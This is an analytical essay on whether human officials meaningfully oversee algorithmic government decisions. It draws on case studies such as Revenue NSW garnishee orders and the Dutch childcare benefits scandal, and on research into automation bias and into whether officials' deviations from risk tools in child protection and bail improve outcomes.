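An order to take a fine from someone's bank account could do great harm even when the amount was correct. Some people found their account empty just after their welfare payment had arrived. The system recorded what they owed but had little information about what they needed to live on, and debtors usually learned of the order after the money had gone. Some of those affected began to contact the state Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies.

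The number of orders rose from about 7,000 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The number of people affected is hard to determine because one debtor can be the subject of several orders.

Revenue NSW responded to the complaints by leaving a minimum of just over A$500 in each account and trying to exclude vulnerable people. These changes reduced the harm, but the Ombudsman also asked who was making the decisions. His 2021 special report to the state parliament, *The new machinery of government*, published advice from senior lawyers that the fully automated process had been unlawful. Parliament had given the discretion to a person, who could use a computer to help but could not let it make the decision. The process failed the same requirement of a mental process that had caused Joseph Pintarich to lose his dispute with the federal tax office.

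In 2019 Revenue NSW began requiring an official to authorise the orders before they went to the banks, though the system still selected the debtors. She authorised the orders in bulk, using summary information, without considering each debtor's situation.

The official could hardly have made a real decision about any individual order. At the 2018–19 volume, there would have been roughly 6,400 orders every working day, and spending ten seconds on each would have taken almost 18 hours. She could notice that a batch was unusually large and stop it, which is a useful check on the system. But she couldn't know that one debtor had written to say the money was for his rent, so she couldn't take that into account.

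The rule against fettering would have required that an official receive the debtor's letter and be able to withhold the order, even if the discretion had moved to the people who set the minimum balance and the exclusions. In a second report, in 2024, the Ombudsman concluded that Revenue NSW had issued garnishee orders unlawfully.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the final amount later. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed sums that many could not repay. The risk model and the strict reading of the law did different kinds of damage, although accounts of the scandal often blame an algorithm.

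From 2013, the tax office used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials handled the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials did not know why an application had scored highly, so they could not check whether the reason applied to the parent applying, and the high score alone may have biased them.

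Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. Under the strict reading of the law, if an official found a gap in the file and the parent could not show that she had paid her full share, the tax office held that she had no right to any allowance for the year. For example, a mother with childcare costs of €12,000 might receive an allowance of €10,000 and owe €2,000 herself. If she could prove only €1,800 of her share, she had to repay the whole €10,000. If the allowance had been proportional to the costs she had paid, she would have had to repay about €170.

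An official who saw that this was absurd had no obvious way to correct it. The statute had no general hardship clause, and the Raad van State upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years. The tax office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency, and refused many of them a payment plan.

The two problems could occur separately. The strict reading was older than the model, and it ruined parents whom the office had found through a tip or an ordinary check. Selecting parents fairly would only have spread the same harsh demands more evenly. A proportionate rule would have made the debts much smaller, but the office would still have investigated people partly because of their nationality.

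In October 2019 the Raad van State changed course and held that the tax office could set the allowance in proportion to what a parent had paid. Parliament had not changed the relevant text, so the law had apparently allowed more discretion than officials and judges had believed. Parliament added a hardship clause in 2020, and in 2021 the judges acknowledged that they had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

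The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found in 2020 that the tax office had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. A broader parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), followed in February 2024. It faulted parliament and the courts as well as the government, and warned that something similar could happen again.

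Affected parents are entitled to at least €30,000. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them. Compensating them has required much individual review, and parents who claim more than the standard amount have faced long waits.

### Sorting the causes

Each programme had more than one cause, and adding an official would have dealt with only some of them.

| Cause | Where it occurred | What it would take to correct it |
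|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | MiDAS cases that the computer resolved; Revenue NSW before 2019 | An official who examines the case before the decision takes effect |
| No power | MiDAS staff bound by the logic trees; Dutch officials under the all-or-nothing reading | Authority to depart from the result, with a legal ground for doing so |
| No information | Unexplained Dutch risk scores; unanswered MiDAS questionnaires; bulk approval at Revenue NSW | The reason for the result, and contact with the person concerned |
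| No time | Bulk approval at Revenue NSW | Fewer cases for each official, or a selection of those that need attention |
| An unlawful rule | Income averaging in Robodebt | Stopping the rule and reopening all the decisions based on it |

Lack of time is the hardest of these to prove. It is clear from Revenue NSW's figures, but in the other programmes officials might have reached the same results even with a whole day for each file. Researchers have used experiments on automation bias to test the separate question of whether people with enough time and power notice a wrong result.

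The unlawful rule differs from the rest because a reviewer who diligently corrects individual cases can hide it. Suppose an office calculates debts for 100,000 people by averaging each person's income, 2,000 of them object, and officials correct all 2,000 debts within a week. The office's record on objections would look excellent, but the other 98,000 people would still have debts calculated by an unlawful method. Some of them may owe something, but the office cannot know who until it checks their actual income.

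Before hiring more reviewers, a public body can test whether its instructions are causing the wrong results. It can ask experienced officials to apply the instructions exactly to a few dozen files, with as much time and information as they want. Lawyers then decide the same files from the statute alone. If the two groups repeatedly disagree in the same way, the instructions are at fault, and the office should suspend them for everyone.

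## Do officials notice wrong results, or follow them?

An official with enough power and time to overrule a computer may still sign a wrong refusal because the computer produced it, a tendency known as automation bias. She may also reject a correct refusal because she recently saw the same computer make a mistake, which is known as algorithm aversion. Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from aviation and health care, and studies of officials are fewer and more recent.

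### Why people follow or reject a result

When a system is usually right, checking its results looks like wasted effort. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An official makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong result despite evidence against it, as a clerk would if she confirmed the tenant's refusal even though the file held a recent payslip that contradicted it. In an error of omission, the official overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if the system marked some files "check wages", a clerk might never look at the wages in the others.

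Time pressure and complex tasks can both increase over-reliance, according to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. Part of the reason is that disagreeing with a result can take much longer than accepting it. If a clerk needs 30 seconds to accept a result and 20 minutes to read the file, telephone the applicant and write down why she disagrees, one deviation takes as long as 40 acceptances. An office that counts only finished files will consider her slow.

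Fear of blame often has the same effect. If the clerk accepts a wrong result, she can blame the system, but if she deviates and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone. Experiments have nevertheless found that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. The effect probably depends on what they have to answer for. If an office demands reasons only for deviations, following the result is the safer choice, as it would be under the approval rule that consultants proposed in Michigan.

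Algorithm aversion often begins when people see a system make a mistake, and it grows when they see the same mistake again. Some then prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. For example, a caseworker who has corrected outdated incomes all month may start to doubt the system's correct calculations too. People also dislike having no influence on the result, and in experiments they knowingly gave up some accuracy for a little control.

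### Advice that fits what people already think

Many officials follow some results and distrust others, and they may follow the ones that suit them. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this selective adherence in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence about the teacher that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

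Participants did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. This comparison shows whether people give advice more weight because it comes from a computer, but it cannot rule out that they follow bad advice too readily whoever gives it.

In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. When the researchers later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they did not find this pattern. They ran that study shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggested that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result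 may reflect the timing of the study more than how officials generally behave.

Professional experience can have an effect similar to that of a stereotype. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just like I thought*, ran an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers in May and June 2021. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing), and together they completed 294. In each scenario, the officer had to choose which of two locations to go to in order to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended a location.

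The researchers had learned from interviews that officers would expect to wait near the motorway, because people who rob cash machines nearly always flee by motorway in fast cars. The system randomly recommended this location or the other one, with or without a short explanation. Afterwards the officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

| Advice | Average trust without explanation | Average trust with explanation |
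|---|---|---|
| Against the officers' intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with the officers' intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Advice that agreed with intuition raised trust by 0.38 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following the advice, but this estimate is very uncertain, and the true increase could be close to zero.

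Officers had more trust in advice that matched their intuition, but their trust in advice that went against it was still well above the middle of the scale. Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought is therefore too strong. The effect itself is also in some doubt, because officers who received unexplained advice that matched their intuition had more trust in technology generally, by just under 0.6 points, than those who received unexplained advice that went against it. The researchers think this difference had little influence and may itself have resulted from the advice.

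The experiment also measured whether the recommended location agreed with officers' intuition, not whether it was correct. An officer who rejects advice because it feels wrong will catch some of the system's errors but miss any that match her own intuition. If a model sends police too often to a neighbourhood that officers already distrust, their review will do little to correct it.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

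Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally provided a more realistic test. Call screeners at its child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of possible neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarises hundreds of pieces of administrative data in a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being placed outside the home reached 18, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

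Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so it could score a family with a history in the child welfare system as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. They studied 11,802 referrals, leaving out those the county had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

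| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that should not have appeared | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 in all other cases | around 30% |

Screeners investigated families whose displayed score was too low about twice as often as other families with the same displayed score, so they were not blindly following the screen. Social workers later opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited. When a family should have had the mandatory label, screeners were about as likely to investigate if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as if it was correct.

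The tool did influence the screeners. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the families it would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71 per cent of those it did label mandatory. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county had no capacity for more.

But the screeners did not necessarily notice that the scores were wrong. They had heard the call and could open the family's records, and this information often indicated the same risk as the correct score would have. A screener who hears that a toddler has been alone since the morning will send someone whether the score is 12 or 19. Nobody discovered the fault until some time after the tool was introduced. Officials can therefore decide many cases well without realising that their system is faulty.

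The screeners were also better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a score was too high, they investigated about as often as they did for correctly scored families, except at the top of the scale. Even there, they investigated 57 per cent of the families who had received the mandatory label by mistake. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for other reasons. But a screener probably has more to fear from overlooking an abused child than from investigating a family needlessly, and a screener who decided against investigating a family with the mandatory label also had to ask a supervisor.

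De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners followed the mandatory policy less readily for one racial group in a way that would add to existing disadvantages, and no link with poverty in the family's neighbourhood. But in the US state of Kentucky, a 2019 study by Alex Albright, which they cite, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated recommended sentences, judges were more likely to accept a mistake that was too lenient on a violent offender than one that was too harsh. Officials may therefore correct errors in one direction only, and a single deviation rate would not show this.

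### Why Polish clerks rarely said no

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres divided unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on the information society, a clerk interviewed each person, and a computer system gave each piece of data between 0 and 8 points and used the total to assign a profile. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2 per cent of people received profile I, 65 per cent profile II and 33 per cent profile III. People with profile III had less chance of getting help, and single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to receive it.

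Clerks had good reason to doubt these profiles. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the method used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model (a statistical model for measuring characteristics that nobody can observe directly). The method's designers had also fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. In a government evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

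Yet the clerks were reluctant to override the profiles. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why. They looked at ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance of the clerks, the role of managers and working conditions. Clerks also differed in how responsible they felt for the decision. According to HIIG, the rules made it difficult to change someone's category.

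Some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. With a system like this one, a clerk who thinks a man needs training and knows which answers lead to the third profile could help him choose a different answer during the interview. The system would then calculate the profile she wanted, and the statistics would count it as accepted.

Suppose a job centre profiles 1,000 people and its clerks change ten of the profiles. In each of the other 990 cases, a clerk may have checked the profile and found it reasonable, adjusted the person's answers beforehand, disagreed but thought it hopeless to argue with her manager, or accepted the profile without checking it. Only the last of these is blind acceptance, and the 1 per cent rate of changes does not show how common it is.

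These distinctions also determine what would help. Training clerks to be more critical makes little sense if they are already critical but their manager discourages them from acting on their doubts. In a later article, *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research has concentrated on officials' mental limitations and neglected their circumstances. She groups the influences on officials in the Polish case into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

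### Do explanations and warnings help?

An explanation could help an official spot a mistake if it names something she can check, such as the year of a tenant's income figure. But in some research, explanations also persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. Explanations of Facebook's news feed helped people understand the system better, but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

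Explanations had little effect on the Dutch police officers, raising their trust by 0.13 points, a difference that may well be due to chance. A larger study might find a small effect, though Selten and colleagues question whether it would matter much in practice. More trust would not necessarily be an improvement. An office needs officials to trust the system appropriately, relying on it when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong.

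*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested whether written, visual or combined explanations from a predictive policing system helped retired police officers and lay people to build appropriate trust in it. None of the three did. The combined form made the former officers feel more trust in the system, but they did not make better decisions.

It is hard to predict how explanations of the scores would have affected screeners in Allegheny County. If the screen had listed the data behind each score, a screener might have noticed that a family with a long history was listed with no earlier reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues also see a risk that screeners would have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

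People rely less on a system when they hear or see that it is less accurate, so a general warning about accuracy can reduce how often they follow it. But such a warning does not identify which results are wrong. If 15 of 100 results are wrong and the warning makes an official reject 20 at random, she will on average reject 3 wrong results and 17 correct ones. A warning about a particular file, such as "recent wages differ from the tax record", gives her something to investigate.

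An office could also ask officials to record their own judgement before they see the result. This would keep the result from influencing what they look for in the file and make any disagreement visible. But the police experiment suggests that an officer who has already committed to a judgement may find it even easier to dismiss advice that goes against her intuition. Asking her to record only the facts first might avoid some of this. Both ideas are plausible, but neither the Dutch police study nor the Allegheny study tested them. This is a good example of why, as Green (2022) argues, agencies should have to show empirical evidence for any human oversight they propose before they adopt an algorithm.

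The systems in these studies produced scores, profiles or locations, and most of the findings date from before 2025. These findings do not show how often officials accept mistakes from a language model, a system that generates text. A draft letter includes reasons, and a sentence based on a wrong fact reads as smoothly as a correct one. A language model could write the tenant a clear and polite refusal that cites the right article but the wrong year's income, and a clerk who checked only the letter would not notice the error.

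### Why the findings differ

Whether officials notice wrong results or follow them depends partly on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle establish the truth, such as whether an engine has failed, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where everyone makes mistakes, including the algorithm. Establishing the tenant's current income resembles diagnosis, while estimating whether a child will be safe next year is forecasting. If an office uses one system for both, its staff may trust the income results too much and be too suspicious of the safety forecasts.

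Expertise helps when it gives officials another way to reach an answer. The Allegheny screeners had learned to assess calls and read the records before they saw a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, since they might never practise without it. But the police officers' expertise also gave them firm expectations, and experts are prone to confirmation bias too.

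Officials also need information that can show them a result is wrong. The hotline screeners heard the caller's story, which did not pass through the faulty database. The official who approved garnishee orders in bulk at Revenue NSW had no separate source of information, so scepticism alone would hardly have helped her.

Accountability is harder to compare, because both the hotline and the Polish job centres made it harder to deviate from the algorithm's result than to accept it. Yet the Allegheny screeners, with their supervisors' approval, declined to investigate about a third of the cases labelled mandatory. The county did not expect them to follow the score every time, since it measured only one of the factors they had to consider. Polish clerks worked under an ambiguous policy and electronic surveillance, and some found it easier to work around the computer than to override it.

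## Are decisions better when officials deviate?

An official who reviews algorithmic results can correct wrong ones, but she can also spoil right ones. Let e be the share of results that are wrong, d the share of these that she corrects, and f the share of right results that she replaces with wrong decisions. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the housing office's system decides 1,000 applications and gets 8 per cent of them wrong, so 80 results are wrong and 920 are right. A caseworker reviews them all and corrects 60 per cent of the mistakes, so she fixes 48 and misses 32. If she also wrongly changes 3 per cent of the right results, she adds about 28 mistakes, and the total falls from 80 to about 60. If she wrongly changes about 5 per cent, the total stays at about 80. At 8 per cent, she adds about 74 mistakes, and the total rises to about 106.

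The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for officials to improve on its results. If only 1 per cent of the results were wrong and an official corrected 60 per cent of those errors, she could wrongly change no more than about 0.6 per cent of the correct results without increasing the total number of errors. This is one reason to send officials selected files in which mistakes are more common.

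When a case has only two possible outcomes, such as grant or refuse, the condition is met only if more than half of her deviations are right. At a 3 per cent spoiling rate, she deviates about 76 times and is right 63 per cent of the time. At 8 per cent, she deviates about 122 times and is right 39 per cent of the time. An office can therefore learn a lot by having lawyers check a sample of deviations, although this won't reveal the 32 mistakes she missed.

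### Weighing errors by harm

A tenant who is wrongly refused may lose her flat, whereas the office can usually reclaim a small overpayment. To allow for this, the office can multiply each side of the condition by the average harm of the mistakes on that side. The caseworker who corrects 48 mistakes and adds 74 still does more good than harm if the mistakes she corrects are, on average, more than about 1.5 times as harmful as those she adds. This could be true if she mostly corrects wrong refusals and is a little too generous to others. The caseworker who adds only 28 mistakes could do net harm if she corrects small errors of calculation but wrongly refuses 28 tenants.

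The data do not contain these weights, so someone has to choose them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make a similar point about risk scores in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. Lowering the threshold for "high risk" from 45 to 20 per cent catches more people who will reoffend, but also more who won't. They consider the choice of threshold normative, not empirical.

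### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The condition is useful only if someone can find out which decisions were wrong. For housing benefit, lawyers can do this by taking a random sample of files, including refusals nobody objected to, and working out what the statute required. Identifying wrong decisions is much harder when the decision depends on a prediction.

Suppose a licensing officer considers 1,000 would-be taxi drivers, licenses 800 and refuses 200. Over the next two years, 40 of the 800 cause a serious accident. The algorithm would also have refused 200 people, but only 100 of them were people she refused. Of the 100 drivers she licensed against its advice, 12 caused an accident, which following the algorithm would have prevented. But the algorithm would also have licensed 100 people she refused, and because they never drove a taxi, nobody knows how many would have caused an accident.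 The total under the algorithm could have been anywhere from 28, if none of them had, to 128, if all of them had. Her total of 40 is within that range, so it is impossible to tell from the records whether her deviations helped.

When an officer refuses someone a driving licence, researchers can't observe how that person would have driven. They call this the selective labels problem. Assuming that refused applicants would have driven like licensed drivers with the same score may give the wrong answer because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the officer may have acted on information missing from the data. If she refused a man because his former employer told her he drank at work, he is probably a greater risk than his score suggests.

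Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared American bail judges with an algorithm. Using only best-case and worst-case assumptions about the defendants whom the judges had detained, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

A decision can also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. If a social worker visits a family and arranges help, a child who was in danger may stay safely at home, and the warning will then look like a false alarm.

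### A randomised trial in child protection

In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) avoided much of this problem by allocating a tool at random and using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates the family. Their trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children whom callers had reported to child protection.

In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. For the other families, the screen showed no score. The team heard the caller's allegation before anyone looked up the score, which it was free to ignore.

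The algorithm used the family's history but not the current allegation, so the workers always had information it lacked. Their training covered cases in which they should not follow the score. For example, state law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and scores low. A child with a long history scores high, but the team should not investigate if the new call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

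Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit that often accompany maltreatment into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose team could see the tool's score. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance 4.6 per cent of the time. Researchers conventionally want this probability, called the p-value, to be below 5 per cent.

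| Kind of hospital visit | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

None of the six changes is conclusive on its own, but all are in the same direction. The share of children with extreme levels of harm also fell, from about 1.5 to 0.6 per cent, though Grimon and Mills had not registered that comparison in advance.

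The teams achieved this without investigating more families or shifting their investigations towards children with high scores. They seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when teams did not have it. Teams with the score also mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation slightly more often in their notes. Perhaps the score saved them the work of piecing together the family's history and left more time for the call itself. The benefit was largest in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

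This is good evidence that social workers decide better with such a tool than without it, but weaker evidence that their deviations improved on the tool. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law would not have allowed one. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule that investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that skipping children whom the workers had investigated would have caused no additional harm. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the workers with the tool did slightly better than the simulated rule. The difference was well within the margin of error, so the two may be equally good at preventing harm to children.

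The simulation is also relevant to whether an agency should make investigations compulsory above a certain score. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom the team did not investigate later came to much more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. With the tool, the difference was only 0.1. Once teams could see the score, they already chose to investigate most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have protected.

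### Differences between groups

Averages can hide deviations that help some families at the expense of others. In the Colorado trial, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families came to more harm than other children when teams had no score. The gaps for these groups and for Black children seemed to shrink by 50 to 80 per cent when teams had the score, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true change could be zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after finding an error in how their software had combined the groups.

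Investigations can be intrusive and frightening, so it also matters whom the teams investigated. Without the score, they investigated Black children with below-average risk about 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar risk. With the score, the two rates were about the same. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

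Under the simulated rule, Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated significantly more often than when workers decided on their own. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the additional investigations would have protected those children better. The workers and the algorithm may therefore each have corrected one of the other's tendencies.

A much larger set of decisions comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared screeners' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with those the county's tool would have made alone. After they had written their paper, the county told them their dataset contained errors and sent a new one. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation on the new data, which covered 35,697 children after the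 tool's introduction.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The tool's gap is larger partly because the hypothetical rule would require an investigation of every child with a high score. That is 58 per cent of all the children, more than the screeners investigated. But the gap is also larger in relative terms. Under the rule, Black children would have been investigated 36 per cent more often than white children, compared with 16 per cent more often when screeners used the tool.

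Stapleton and colleagues conclude that screeners reduced the algorithm's disparity, which is true when their decisions are compared with those the tool would have made alone. The gap in the screeners' decisions barely changed from the period before the tool, however, so they prevented the tool from widening it. A smaller gap also does not prove that the decisions were fairer, since nobody knows how many children in each group needed an investigation.

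The correction had a bigger effect on the comparison of accuracy. With the old data, the tool alone would have been correct for 51.0 per cent of the children and the screeners for 46.5 per cent. With the new data, the screeners were more accurate, at 50.4 per cent compared with 48.4 per cent for the tool. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about who was more accurate. They also doubt this measure of accuracy, because the screeners were not trying to predict the outcomes that the tool predicts.

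### Judges with less to go on

Studies of courts offer more evidence on the accuracy of deviations, but a bail judge's task differs from most administrative work. The judge predicts what a defendant will do, and usually doesn't learn what the people she detained would have done. A caseworker deciding on a benefit normally establishes a fact, and can ask the applicant for a document if she is unsure. Her manager can also tell her how to handle a certain type of case. The results for judges therefore apply more readily to predictions, such as those used to choose which restaurants to inspect, than to factual questions, such as a tenant's income.

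Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode about 12 per cent of the recommendations to release, 54 per cent of those to detain, and 18 per cent of all recommendations.

A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks the city should release more people, which does not make her a worse predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed a court date or been arrested again, and compared that with the number among the 80 she released.

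The researchers estimated how detained defendants would have behaved if released by relying on the court's more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release nearly everyone below a certain score. Because these judges receive the same mix of defendants as their colleagues, their cases show roughly how all defendants with such scores would behave if released. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across more and less lenient judges.

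One study of judges found that 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges deviated no less often than the others, and for defendants with similar files, but they seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and became harsher with low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent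 crime while on release.

A limit on the number of deviations would therefore restrict good and bad judges alike. Letting only the good judges deviate would require identifying them, and the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise for that, even with hundreds of cases each. An office with five caseworkers could not identify its good ones from outcomes alone. Teaching all of them which information matters would be more realistic.

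These judges also had little to add, since they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and seldom asked the defendant anything. The Colorado teams had a new allegation, several colleagues and time to discuss the case. These conditions may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, although neither study tested this directly.

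Another American study was less negative about human judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk tool in court, by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, which covered 1,891 cases. When the court had the tool's advice, it followed the recommendation about 70 per cent of the time, but the advice did not significantly change how often it was wrong about who would reoffend. A further analysis suggested that the tool alone would have been less accurate than human decisions made without it, and would have imposed cash bail too often.

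According to Grimon and Mills, the trial evaluated only one judge, so it cannot show how judges in general would respond. But its result is consistent with the reasoning that a weaker tool makes more mistakes for a person to correct, which makes it easier for deviations to help.

### Deviating for another purpose

A deviation can look like a mistake because the official was pursuing a goal the researchers did not measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It was less serious in the bail study, because those judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct.

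In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but that this did not reduce imprisonment or detectably improve public safety. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that judges followed fewer than half of the guidelines' recommendations to keep someone out of prison.

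Young people received high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of crime. But judges have long been lenient with young people, whom they consider less blameworthy. After Virginia introduced the scores, young offenders became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

A study that counts only new offences will classify leniency towards a 20-year-old with a high risk score as an error, although the judge may have known about the risk and still thought prison wrong for him. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that studies of bail have overestimated judges' mistakes for this reason, since judges may also be reluctant to lock up teenagers before trial. Angelova and colleagues partly addressed this concern by analysing defendants of different ages separately, and found similar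 results.

Administrative law determines which other purposes officials may pursue. For example, a caseworker who reduces a father's debt under a hardship clause is not claiming that the system miscalculated it, so her office should not count the difference from the original amount as a mistake. It should check whether the clause applied and whether she would treat similar cases the same way.

The Virginia study also shows why not every deviation can be justified by an unmeasured purpose. Racial disparities did not detectably change statewide, but they grew in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high scores. Albright (2023) found a similar problem with bail. Judges differed in how closely they followed recommendations to be lenient, and this widened the gap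 between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Such a gap can arise even if every judge treats her own defendants alike, for example if the judges who follow the recommendations work in mostly white districts.

### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms have two flaws. People mostly cannot do what these laws expect of them, such as recognising wrong results. The laws also let a public body present a flawed system as safe because an official is nominally in charge, and blame that official when the system fails. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

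Much of the court evidence supports his first point, since most bail judges made their decisions worse by deviating. A laboratory experiment that Green ran with Yiling Chen in 2019 also supports it. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise it, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

The Colorado trial is evidence against any general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but it is consistent with Green's remedy, because the county had the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. The workers there had information the algorithm lacked, training on when to disregard the algorithm, and colleagues to consult. A statute that only says "a human must take the decision" guarantees none of these. The Colorado results would not support an agency that leaves oversight to a lone clerk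 with a confirm button, because Grimon and Mills tested a different form of oversight.

His point about legitimacy is harder to test in an experiment, but Revenue NSW illustrates it. The official there approved garnishee orders in bulk without exercising any judgement.

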